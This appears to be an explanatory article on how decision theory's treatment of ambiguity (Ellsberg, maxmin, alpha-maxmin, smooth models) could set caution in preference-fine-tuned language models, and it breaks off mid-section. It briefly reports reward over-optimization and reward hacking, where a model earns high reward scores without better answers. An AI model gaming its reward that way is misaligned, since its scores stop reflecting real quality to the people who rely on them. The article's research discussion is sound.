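# Ambiguity aversion in preference fine-tuning: how cautious should a trained model be?

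## What does training on human preferences leave unknown?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of writing to produce text piece by piece. After this first training, it can continue almost any text, but not always helpfully, so developers add further stages. In one of these, preference fine-tuning, they show people pairs of answers, record which answer each person prefers, and adjust the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind.

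Human preference data are always incomplete. Raters disagree with one another and see only a small sample of what users will ask, so the finished model has to answer requests that nobody has rated. Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the decision-maker has no single probability distribution to trust, and they call someone who avoids it ambiguity-averse. Preference ambiguity is uncertainty about what people want that a language model's training data do not reduce to one trusted distribution. Developers can train a model to respond to it with more or less caution. Economists have exact theories of that choice, and machine learning researchers have run a growing number of experiments on it.

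### From comparisons to a trained model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three phases. Developers first train the model to imitate good example answers. The result serves as the reference policy, written π_ref. A policy is a rule that gives each possible answer y a probability, given the prompt x. In the second phase the reference policy writes two answers to the same prompt and a rater picks the better one. Developers assume that a hidden reward r(x, y), a number for how good the answer is, drives the choice through the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

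P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time, an answer with a 1-point lead wins 73% of comparisons, and one with a 3-point lead wins 95%. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to score any answer to any prompt, choosing weights that maximize the probability the formula gives to the recorded choices.

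In the third phase they train the language model itself to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the answers that the new policy π writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of that distance. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves some variety. The problem has an exact solution:

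π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, and Z(x) rescales the results to sum to one. Halving β squares the factor.

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy without training a separate reward model. They rearrange the formula for the optimal policy to express the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Developers can then fit the policy directly to the comparisons with a classification loss. The policy still implicitly defines a reward function, so DPO also lacks any information missing from the comparisons.

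Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. A more serious limitation is that the formula for the optimal policy uses a single number for each answer's reward, so a score based on a thousand comparisons has the same effect as an equal score based on guesswork.

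### What more data would remove, and what it would not

The most obvious gap is a shortage of comparisons. In *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out that datasets are also uneven. An item can rank high after a handful of comparisons, and a standard Bradley-Terry fit, which looks for the single most likely set of scores, ignores how few there were.

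In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) tested how much reward model scores depend on chance. They trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs. When all ten scored the same correct answer to the question of who created Superman, their scores differed widely. Across four sets of benchmark answers, the variance among the ten scores for an answer ranged from about 3 to 14. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, and in the Bradley-Terry formula a 2-point lead raises an answer's predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%.

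Some of that spread could reflect no real disagreement, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of the scale and reward models' scores can therefore differ by a harmless constant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring reward uncertainty, recommends centring the scores to correct for this. To avoid the problem, Banerjee and colleagues also looked at the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, where any constant cancels, and found substantial variation there too. But their ten models were not very independent. They shared one frozen network, the small open model Gemma-2B, and differed only in a final layer of 2,048 weights, which the team trained for half a pass through the data. Much of the disagreement may come from random starting values that such short training didn't remove. Even so, a developer who trains only one reward model can't see how much its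 scores would have differed in another training run.

Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge epistemic, and more comparisons reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the labels themselves. Suppose a system predicts that answer A has a 50% chance of beating answer B. This could be because every reward function that fits the data gives A a 50% chance, or because half of them predict a sure win for A and the other half a sure win for B. The variance of the predicted label is 0.25 in both cases, but it is all aleatoric in the first and all epistemic in the second. Another hundred ratings would substantially change the prediction only in the second case.

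Raters also make mistakes, get tired and change their minds. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that more data will reduce uncertainty about prompts and answers but is unlikely to resolve uncertainty about human preference, because people are subjective and inconsistent and their judgments change over time. That claim is too strong for purely random errors. If errors are equally likely whichever answer a rater prefers, and occur less than half the time, they make a preference look weaker than it is but don't reverse it, so enough ratings will show which answer is preferred. The strength of the preference remains uncertain unless somebody knows the error rate. Averaging more ratings doesn't remove errors that consistently favor one answer.

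Developers also cannot simply remove the careless raters. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the variation in each rater's judgements on a theme with the variation that random responses would produce. Most raters in the PluriHarms dataset were more consistent than chance. The raters' scores formed one continuous spread, with no separate cluster of careless raters to remove.

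Much of the apparent noise in preference data comes from people who have clear but different preferences. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two datasets in which several people rated every pair of answers, and found diverging preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In samples of these pairs that they sorted by hand, answer length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements respectively, an underspecified request in 20% and 22%, and outright errors in the answers in only 14% and 24%. Standard reward models obscured the disagreement by predicting about as decisive a win on pairs that split the raters as on pairs where they agreed. Even when most MultiPref raters called a tie, a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority votes gave its favoured answer a 66% chance of winning, compared with 79% when the raters agreed on a winner.

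Engineers do not always distinguish annotators' accidental errors from their disagreements. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), for example, classifies all variability between annotators as aleatoric uncertainty. That label suits accidental errors but is a poor fit for lasting differences in taste, because choices based on taste become predictable once we know who is choosing. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, more usefully distinguishes systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation.

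If each rater casts a single anonymous vote, adding raters does not reveal which answer is better on average. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 point and 30% prefer answer B by 4 points. B is better on average by half a point, yet A wins 52% of the comparisons under the Bradley-Terry formula. A population in which everybody prefers A by 0.07 points would produce the same 52%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that no number of anonymous comparisons is enough to learn the average reward. The learned ranking can even depend on which alternatives were in the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, with two types of user and unlimited data, DPO's top-ranked answer changes when a third answer's share of the sampled alternatives rises from 2% to 4%.

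Several comparisons from the same person do help. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, asked how many repeats it takes to rank language models by average utility. Their answer is encouraging: the number needed per user and task grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Existing data are thinner than that. The public voting site LM Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 dataset, fewer than three each. The proof also treats a person's repeated verdicts on one pair as independent draws, which people who remember their first reply will not supply. (Whether the average is the right way to combine people who disagree is a separate question.)

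A rater's choice can also depend on facts that never reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such facts hidden context. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. If four in five customers have no use for information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, that information loses four comparisons in five, whether the remaining students find it mildly useful or cannot afford college without it. The researchers prove that, with unlimited data, standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives. More data of the same kind would make that ranking more precise but would not show how much the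 grant matters to the students who need it. To learn that, developers would have to record the context or ask about it.

The last gap appears during training. As the policy improves its score, it starts to write answers unlike any that raters saw, so the reward model has to extrapolate. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, known as over-optimization, as high scores without better answers. Ratings of the new answers help with this far more than additional ratings of the old ones. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accordingly distinguishes offline RLHF, which works from a fixed dataset, from online RLHF, which collects further preferences during training. But good preference data are slow and expensive to gather, and every round of training changes the policy again.

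### Risk, ambiguity and a running example

Suppose somebody asks a model which household cleaning products give off toxic gas when mixed. The request is benign if the person wants to avoid an accident and harmful if they want to hurt someone. The best guess is an 80% chance that it is benign. The model can answer in full, give a partial answer that names a few products to keep apart, or refuse.

| Response | Value if benign | Value if harmful | Expected value at 80% benign |
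|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 10 | −6 | 6.8 |
| Partial answer | 6 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. The expected value of the full answer is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−6) = 6.8, and a model that is neutral towards ambiguity uses the 80% estimate without adjustment and answers in full. The standard pipeline also uses the estimate without adjustment, but its KL penalty keeps some probability on the other responses. If the reference policy gives each response a one-third chance and β is 1, the exact solution above puts 88% on the full answer, 12% on the partial answer and 0.3% on the refusal.

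Decision theorists call uncertainty "risk" when the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, and "ambiguity" when they are not. If a developer has followed up thousands of requests with a particular wording and found that 80% were benign, a model that receives another such request faces risk. If the 80% was instead extrapolated from a few similar prompts on which raters disagreed, the model faces ambiguity.

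An objective can be averse to risk or to ambiguity. One simple risk-averse objective subtracts a standard deviation from each expected value. This lowers the full answer to 0.4 and the partial answer to 2.4 and leaves the refusal at 1, so the partial answer scores highest, however solid the evidence for the 80%. An ambiguity-averse objective leaves the values at 6.8, 4.8 and 1 as long as the 80% is trustworthy, and favors more cautious answers only as the 80% becomes less trustworthy. Economists usually account for risk aversion by measuring payoffs in utility. If the payoffs in the table are already utilities of this kind, any further caution concerns only the probability.

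Epistemic uncertainty does not always amount to ambiguity. A developer who trusts one distribution over reward functions can average over it and is back with known odds. Machine-learning papers tend to say "risk" in either case. Xu and colleagues, for example, call their policy risk-averse, although the danger they want it to avoid is that of sparsely compared items. The mathematics can coincide as well. Hahami and colleagues derive a cautious replacement for an uncertain reward r with distribution p, which reads, with θ for the setting that governs its strength:

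−θ log E_p[exp(−r/θ)]

In finance, this formula is called the entropic risk measure, and it discounts a gamble for risk when the odds p are known. It also equals the lowest total an adversary could reach by replacing p with another distribution Q, where the total is the expected reward under Q plus a penalty of θ times the KL divergence of Q from p. In this second interpretation, p is a best guess that might be wrong. Because the formula is the same in both cases, which interpretation fits a developer depends on what p describes and how far the developer trusts it.

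Doubt about the 80% figure does not always change the decision. The full answer has the highest expected value when the chance of a benign reading is above 60%, the partial answer when it is between one in six and 60%, and the refusal when it is lower. If every probability the developer considers plausible is above 60%, an ambiguity-averse model and a neutral one both answer in full. Their choices can differ only when the data do not rule out a probability below 60%.

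## Why do people avoid unknown odds, and what does judging by the worst case recommend?

The economist Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Ellsberg used a thought experiment to show how the difference can affect people's choices. He asked readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Before one ball is drawn at random, the reader chooses first between a bet on red and a bet on black, and then between a bet on "red or yellow" and a bet on "black or yellow".

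| Bet pays $100 if the ball is | Winning balls out of 90 |
|---|---|
| red | 30 |
| black | 0 to 60 |
| red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| black or yellow | 60 |

Ellsberg reported that people very often choose to bet on red rather than black, and then on "black or yellow" rather than "red or yellow". Both times they take the bet with a known number of winning balls.

No single set of probabilities is consistent with both choices. Somebody who maximises expected utility and strictly prefers the bet on red to the bet on black must believe that r > b, where r, b and y are the probabilities of red, black and yellow. If the same person strictly prefers the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow, they must also believe that b + y > r + y, and therefore that b > r. Their attitude to risk makes no difference, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing.

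The choices also break the sure-thing principle, a central axiom in the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, under which an outcome that two options share should not affect the choice between them. The two bets in each pair pay the same if the ball is yellow (nothing in the first pair, $100 in the second), so anyone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer red or yellow in the second. When Ellsberg pointed out the conflict to people who had made the usual choices, a number of them kept their answers on reflection, including Savage when Ellsberg last asked him. Many people would even accept a slightly lower chance of winning to have known odds, since they still prefer the bet on red to the bet on yellow after the urn loses one of its red balls.

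Fear of the worst outcome cannot explain this, since all four bets can pay nothing. The bets differ in how much people know about the chances. Ellsberg called this quality of the information ambiguity, and thought it could be high even when there is plenty of information, particularly if the evidence conflicts. A large preference dataset whose raters disagree fits that description.

### How common is the aversion?

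Ambiguity aversion is common but far from universal. *Ambiguity Attitudes and Economic Behavior* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2013) classified half of a representative US sample as ambiguity-averse, 12% as neutral and 37% as ambiguity-seeking.

Attitudes to ambiguity also depend on how likely a win is. *The Distribution and Relevance of Ambiguity Attitudes* (von Gaudecker, Wogrolly and Zimpelmann, 2025) reports that almost 2,200 Dutch adults, on average, sought ambiguity when a win was unlikely and avoided it when a win was likely. They were offered bets on the stock market over six survey waves, and for each event the study looked for the known chance of winning that a person found as good as the bet. A neutral person's figures for an event and its opposite add up to 100%. The average figures were 36% for a gain of more than 10% in six months and 52% for the opposite event, and their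 sum of 88% indicates some aversion. But people also gave 36% to a loss of more than 5%, and only 42% to a bet that paid out on either the large gain or the loss. The two separate figures add up to 72%, so people valued the unlikely events too highly compared with the likelier combination.

The same study sorted people into four groups, each with 20% to 30% of the sample. One group was close to neutral about ambiguity, one was averse to it, one slightly sought it, and the fourth chose too erratically to show much of an attitude. People's attitudes were largely stable from one wave of the study to the next, so most of these differences are lasting.

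Losses complicate matters further. In *Ambiguity Aversion is the Exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) asked 501 people to choose between a bag with a known mix of coloured chips and a bag with an unknown mix. Each person faced only one kind of bet. A second task compared the unknown bag with a range of known odds to identify the people whose choices were consistent with ambiguity neutrality.

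| Bet | Chose the unknown bag, everyone | Chose the unknown bag, without the near-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Win €20, 1 chance in 2 | 39% | 15% |
| Lose €20, 1 chance in 2 | 48% | 65% |
| Win €20, 1 chance in 10 | 58% | 71% |
| Lose €20, 1 chance in 10 | 63% | 28% |

The right-hand column shows a fourfold pattern, with ambiguity aversion for even-chance gains and unlikely losses, and ambiguity seeking for unlikely gains and even-chance losses. This pattern rests on only 17 to 26 people per row, and for unlikely losses it is the opposite of the full sample's result. The firmer finding is that 63% to 78% of the people who faced these four bets were close to neutral. Even in the classic case of an even-chance gain, the median person treated the unknown bag as equal to a known 48% chance.

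Some of the aversion may be suspicion. Chen points out in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?* that in a typical experiment somebody else knows the odds, and people have good reason to avoid betting against the better informed. When Chen removed that asymmetry but kept the ambiguity, subjects preferred the ambiguous bet. Suspicion is probably not the whole explanation, since Kocher and colleagues let people pick their own winning colour and hid the contents of the unknown bag from the experimenters too, and still found mild ambiguity aversion for even-chance gains. But the asymmetry does exist in the cleaning products example, because the person asking knows why they want the information and the model does not. Someone with a harmful purpose can word the request to look harmless, so the model has a reason for caution that a person betting on an honestly filled urn does not have.

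### Maxmin expected utility

The usual choices in Ellsberg's problem make sense if people judge each bet by its worst chance of winning. Betting on red wins with at least 30 balls and betting on black may win with none, so red is better. Black or yellow wins with 60 balls, which is better than red or yellow, which may win with only 30. Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out exactly which preferences are equivalent to following this rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989).

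Their theory starts with a set of states of the world, one of which is true. An act is an option that yields an outcome in each state, and that outcome may be a lottery with known odds. In the cleaning-product example, the states are "benign" and "harmful", and each of the model's responses is an act. Acts can be mixed. In each state, a half-and-half mixture of two acts has an even chance of yielding the first act's outcome or the second's.

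Several standard axioms require preferences to rank all acts consistently, contain no sudden jumps, and favour an act that does at least as well as another in every state. The theory differs from expected utility in two places.

In expected utility theory, someone who prefers act f to act g must also prefer a mixture of f with any third act to the same mixture of g with that act. Ellsberg's typical subject breaks this rule. Mixing the bet on red half and half with the bet on yellow turns a known one-in-three chance of winning into an unknown chance between one in six and one in two. Mixing the bet on black with the bet on yellow in the same way turns an unknown chance into exactly one in three, because black and yellow balls always total 60. A person who prefers red to black can therefore prefer the black mixture to the red one. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep the rule only when the third act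 is constant, meaning that it yields the same thing in every state, and this restricted rule is called certainty independence. Mixing in a constant act dilutes both acts equally and cannot cancel the ambiguity of either, so it gives no reason to reverse the preference.

Their other departure, uncertainty aversion, is the requirement that a person who likes two acts equally must like any mixture of them at least as much. The bets on black and on yellow show why somebody might want this. Either bet could have no winning balls, but the mixture wins one time in three whatever the urn contains. Mixing is a hedge because one bet does well exactly where the other does badly. Under expected utility, such a hedge has no value, since a mixture of two equally good acts is only as good as each of them.

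Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that preferences satisfy all these axioms exactly when some utility function u and some set C of probability distributions exist such that the person ranks every act f by

V(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

The person calculates the act's expected utility under every distribution in the set C and keeps the lowest value. C is closed and convex, meaning it includes its boundary and every weighted average of two of its members. Unless the person is indifferent between all acts, their preferences determine C uniquely. If C contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

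Not everyone who likes to hedge makes Ellsberg's choices. Dean and Ortoleva show in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging* that the link depends on how people treat known odds. Someone who likes to hedge but distorts known probabilities even more pessimistically than unknown ones may prefer the unknown urn. This matters more for describing people than for designing a model, because a developer can simply have the model follow expected utility where the odds are known.

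### What the rule does in the running example

Suppose the developer's best guess is still an 80% chance that the question about cleaning products is benign, but the data are too limited to rule out any probability between 50% and 90%. The middle column gives the lowest expected value of each response over that range. The last column does the same for a developer who can't rule out any probability from 0% to 100%.

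| Response | Worst case, 50% to 90% benign | Worst case, 0% to 100% benign |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | −6 |
| Partial answer | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |

The maxmin model gives the partial answer with the narrower range and refuses with the full range, while a neutral model would answer in full in both cases. None of the three responses does better when the request is harmful than when it is benign, so the worst case is always at the low end of the range. The maxmin model therefore chooses as if the chance of a benign request were 50% with the narrower range and zero with the full range, and the 80% estimate has no effect. For the same reason, choosing randomly among these responses doesn't hedge against the uncertainty. A coin toss between the full answer and the refusal, for example, has a worst case halfway between theirs.

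Hedging becomes useful if the developer adds a response that suits the harmful case. For example, a reply that gives no chemistry but tries to talk the person out of hurting anyone might be worth 0 if the request is benign and 6 if it is harmful. Over the full range, its worst case is 0, the same as the partial answer's. Choosing between the two by a coin flip has an expected value of 3 in either state, which beats the refusal. A single reply that did both jobs half as well would also be worth 3, without the randomizing. A neutral model would not benefit from hedging, because at 80% benign the partial answer alone is worth 4.8.

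### Choosing the range

The table shows how much depends on the set. Neither the urn nor the theorem requires the set to include every probability that the evidence leaves possible. Ellsberg had in mind the distributions that still seem reasonable to a person, and expected this set to shrink as the person draws sample balls. In Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, the set comes from the person's choices. If somebody finds the bet on black exactly as good as a bet with 20 winning balls out of 90, then the lowest number of black balls in their set is 20, even though they may well accept that the urn could contain only five.

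Considering every possible probability would make most evidence useless. Suppose a developer follows up ten similar requests and finds that eight were benign. If the true chance of a benign request were 10%, fewer than one in two million such samples would contain exactly eight benign requests. That result would still be possible, even if the true chance were 1%. A developer who excludes only impossible probabilities will therefore never get far from the last column of the table, however many requests they follow up. Somebody has to decide how implausible a probability must be before the model may ignore it, and that decision partly determines how cautious the model will be.

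Ellsberg himself thought that judging by the worst case alone throws away too much. He proposed scoring each option by

ρ × (expected value under the best estimate) + (1 − ρ) × (worst expected value over the reasonable distributions)

where ρ, between 0 and 1, is the person's confidence in the estimate. If the best estimate for the urn is 30 balls of each colour, any ρ below 1 produces the usual choices. In the running example, with a range of 50% to 90%, the full answer overtakes the partial one as soon as ρ exceeds one third. With the full range, the model refuses while ρ is below about 0.21, gives the partial answer up to 0.75, and answers in full above that.

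This rule is equivalent to a maxmin rule applied to a narrower range. Setting ρ to one third gives the same score as moving both ends of the range a third of the way towards 80%, to about 60% and 87%, and then taking the worst case. More confidence in the estimate therefore has exactly the same effect on the model's choices as a narrower range.

### Weighting the worst case and the best

Maxmin expected utility has no room for people who seek ambiguity. The α-maxmin rule, an older idea associated with the economist Leonid Hurwicz, adds the best case. Hill (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*, writes it as

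V(f) = α × min over P in C of E_P[u(f)] + (1 − α) × max over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

When α is 1, the rule is maxmin, and lower values give more weight to the best case. If the chance that a request is benign could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the full answer is worth 10 − 16α, the partial answer 6 − 6α, and the refusal 1. The model answers in full when α is below 0.4, answers in part when α is between 0.4 and about 0.83, and refuses above that. If the chance is between 50% and 90%, the model never refuses, and it switches from the full to the partial answer when α reaches 0.75.

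The rule also accounts for much of the human evidence. Ellsberg later suggested that with ten colours in the urn many people would prefer the unknown mix, and Hill notes that an α of 0.8 allows for this. If the share of a colour could be anything from 0% to 100%, a bet on it counts as a 20% chance of winning, which is worse than a known 50% with two colours but better than a known 10% with ten. For losses, the same α predicts ambiguity aversion at both levels of likelihood. It therefore matches three of the four cells in Kocher and colleagues' fourfold pattern but does not predict the ambiguity seeking they found for even-chance losses.

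With the extra setting, behaviour may not reveal whether an agent has a wide set of probabilities or a strong aversion to ambiguity. In Hill's example of an urn with two colours, somebody who considers the full range and has an α of 0.7 makes the same choices among ordinary bets as somebody who considers only 30% to 70% and has an α of 1. In the running example, both would value the full answer at −1.2, the partial answer at 1.8 and the refusal at 1. So would a neutral model that believed 30% of such requests to be benign. The reply that tries to dissuade the person distinguishes the neutral model, which values it at 4.2, from the two cautious ones, which both value it at 1.8.

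The two models can still behave differently later. Suppose new evidence leads both to use a range of 50% to 90%. The model with an α of 0.7 now answers in full, while the one with an α of 1 still gives the partial answer. A developer could not have predicted this difference from their earlier behavior, which was identical.

Plain maxmin has the same ambiguity, because the size of the set reflects both how little the agent knows and how cautious it is. Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho (2025) make this point in *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory*, which connects these models to machine learning. A wide set in a trained model could mean poor data or a cautious developer.

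Hill solves this by adding bets whose odds the experimenter states as a range. For example, if an urn holds 100 red and blue balls, with at least 25 of each color, a bet on red has a 25% to 75% chance of winning. Because the experimenter has fixed the range, these bets measure the attitude on its own. The experimenter can offer someone a bet with a chance of winning anywhere from 0% to 100% and find the known chance they consider equally good. If it is 30%, their α is 0.7, and if it is zero, their α is 1.

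Next, the experimenter finds the person's range for an event whose odds nobody has stated, such as a rise in interest rates. The experimenter looks for a stated range that makes the person indifferent between betting on the event and betting on red from the urn, and also between betting against the event and betting on blue. That range is the one the person has in mind for the event.

The method assumes that people treat a range they are told the same way they treat their own doubts, and they may not. It also fails when α is exactly one half, because a person with that α values every range at its midpoint. They value a bet with a chance of winning between 40% and 60% the same as one with a chance between 0% and 100%, so the width of the range can't be inferred from their choices.

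## Can caution be set by degrees?

Maxmin and α-maxmin either include a distribution or exclude it. Two later families of rules are more graded: the smooth ambiguity model gives a weight to each distribution the decision-maker considers, and variational preferences give each a penalty. Both allow caution to increase gradually from neutrality to the worst case, and they coincide for one choice of formula.

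### Averaging over candidate models

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, start from somebody who has several probability distributions in mind and an opinion about how likely each is to be right. One of their examples is a manager who asks several experts for the chance that a venture will succeed, hears different figures, and trusts some of the experts more than others. Each expert's figure is a candidate model. The manager scores an act f by

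V(f) = Σ μ(P) × φ(E_P[u(f)])

where the sum runs over the candidate models P, μ(P) is the weight on each, and φ is an increasing function. In words, the manager works out the expected utility of f under each candidate, passes each result through φ, and takes the weighted average. If φ is a straight line, this amounts to blending the candidates into one distribution and maximising expected utility, so the manager is neutral towards ambiguity.

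A concave φ gets flatter as it rises, so a gain in expected utility adds less to the score than an equal loss takes away. The square root is a simple example. Suppose someone facing Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 others, thinks the 60 are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Winning a bet is worth 1 and losing is worth 0.

| Bet | Chance of winning if the 60 are black / yellow | Average of the square roots | Known chance with the same score |
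|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 or 1/3 | 0.577 | 33% |
| black | 2/3 or 0 | 0.408 | 17% |
| red or yellow | 1/3 or 1 | 0.789 | 62% |
| black or yellow | 2/3 or 2/3 | 0.816 | 67% |

Averaged across the candidates, the bets on red and on black each win one time in three, and the bets on red or yellow and on black or yellow each win two times in three. The person still prefers red to black, and black or yellow to red or yellow, because a concave φ lowers the value of any bet whose expected utility varies across the candidates. A convex φ raises the value of such bets, so it can describe the ambiguity seekers whom maxmin leaves out.

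Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ by comparing a person's attitude to risk in lotteries with known odds to their attitude to risk in bets on which candidate is right, such as which expert is best informed. φ is concave exactly when the person is more risk-averse in the bets than in the lotteries. That can seem sensible, because a 20% guess that a particular expert is best informed is less solid than a 20% chance in a lottery.

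The curvature of φ, −φ″(x)/φ′(x), measures the strength of the aversion. For φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), it equals 1/θ at every x, so a smaller θ means more caution. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that adding the same amount of utility to every outcome leaves all choices unchanged only if φ is linear or exponential. In their example with a logarithmic φ, one option has an expected utility of 0.18 under both of two equally likely candidates, and another has 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other. The first option ranks higher, but adding 50 to both options reverses the ranking. In preference training, comparisons between answers do not fix the zero point of the reward, so with a logarithmic φ an arbitrary constant in the reward model could determine how cautious the language model is.

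In the running example, suppose the developer thinks the chance that the question about cleaning products is benign is either 50% or 90%, with a weight of one quarter on the first figure and three quarters on the second. The average is still 80%. The table shows each score under an exponential φ, converted back into the guaranteed utility that would be equally good.

| θ | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
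|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (neutral) | 6.8 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 4.8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.54 | 4.49 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1 |
| Approaching 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The language model switches from the full answer to the partial one when θ falls just below 2. The last row matches the maxmin values for a range of 50% to 90%. This is consistent with Klibanoff and colleagues, who showed that the ranking approaches maxmin over the candidates as the aversion grows without limit. No setting makes this model refuse, because the partial answer is better than the refusal under both candidates.

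### Epstein's objection

Klibanoff and colleagues use μ to describe a person's information and φ to describe the person's attitude to ambiguity, and they present this separation as a key advantage over maxmin. An economist could then hold the person's beliefs fixed and ask what they would do if more averse to ambiguity, or measure φ in one setting and use it in another.

Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference*, disputes this with a thought experiment. In a six-ball version, a label urn holds two balls marked r and four marked b or g in an unknown proportion. Somebody draws one ball, and its label determines the contents of a colour urn. That urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball if the label is r, one red and two blue if b, and one red and two green if g.

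A person who dislikes ambiguity should prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, and for the same reason a bet on label r to a bet on label b. Epstein treats the three possible contents of the colour urn as the candidate models, so a bet on a label is a bet on which model is right. The theory requires people to judge such bets by ordinary expected utility, which rules out ambiguity aversion towards the labels. Epstein adds that, if anything, people should be more averse to ambiguity about the labels, because they know less about the label urn. The chance of drawing blue is at least one in nine, while the chance of drawing label b could be zero.

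Suppose the person learns that the label urn contains at least one b and at least one g. The bet on blue becomes less ambiguous and should become more attractive. But the same three candidates remain possible, and by symmetry each still has a weight of one third, so only a change in φ can make the bet more attractive. If φ changes with the information, it is not a fixed trait of the person, and Epstein sees no justification for measuring it in a laboratory and applying it to financial markets, as some economists had done.

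Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012) argue in their reply, *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, that Epstein chose the wrong candidates. Because the person has been told something about what the label urn contains, the candidates should be its five possible contents, from zero to four balls marked b. The news then rules out two of the five and leaves φ unchanged. With a square-root φ and equal weights, the bet on blue is worth as much as a known 31.2% chance of winning before the news and a 32.7% chance after it. With Epstein's three candidates, it is worth 21.6% both times. With the five candidates, the bet on label b is worth 25%, less than the bet on blue, as Epstein thought it should be.

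Epstein had partly anticipated this answer and objected that, if theorists may always enlarge the list of possibilities, no behaviour could refute the theory's assumption about bets on the candidates. Klibanoff and colleagues respond that people's information determines the list before anyone sees their choices, and that the assumption can be tested whenever the label urn physically exists. Their reply shows that one φ can fit both situations, but it also makes the separation depend on the list of candidates. The same φ and the same facts put the value of a bet on blue at 31% or 22%, depending on the list. To carry a level of caution from one task to another, a developer would have to describe the uncertainty in both tasks the same way.

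Ordinary choices may not reveal μ and φ separately. If φ is a straight line, for example, any two sets of weights that give the same average distribution lead to the same choices. Klibanoff and colleagues get around this by including bets on which candidate distribution is right, though people rarely face such bets outside a laboratory. In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) derive the smooth model from preferences over ordinary acts alone, for the special case where the person believes that enough data would reveal the true distribution. Enough data would reveal the share of requests with a particular wording that are benign, provided the developer can follow up on what users did.

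Epstein's other thought experiment shows how the smooth model and maxmin predict different behaviour. Two administrators independently fill one urn each with 50 balls, red and blue in unknown proportions. A coin toss can decide which urn a bet on red applies to. Under maxmin the coin toss adds nothing, because both urns could be short of red balls. Under a concave φ the toss helps, because it spreads the exposure over two independent unknowns. If each urn is equally likely to be all red or all blue, someone with a square-root φ values a bet on one urn as much as a known 25% chance of winning, and the coin toss as much as a known 36% chance. Epstein found it natural for an ambiguity-averse person to see no benefit in the toss, while Klibanoff and colleagues think such a person should welcome it. They cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji (Mukerji also co-wrote the reply)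 in which ambiguity aversion went together with a preference for the mixture.

### An adversary who has to pay

Maxmin is equivalent to a game in which an adversary, having seen the chosen act, picks the worst distribution in the set. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, let the adversary pick any distribution p, but at a cost c(p):

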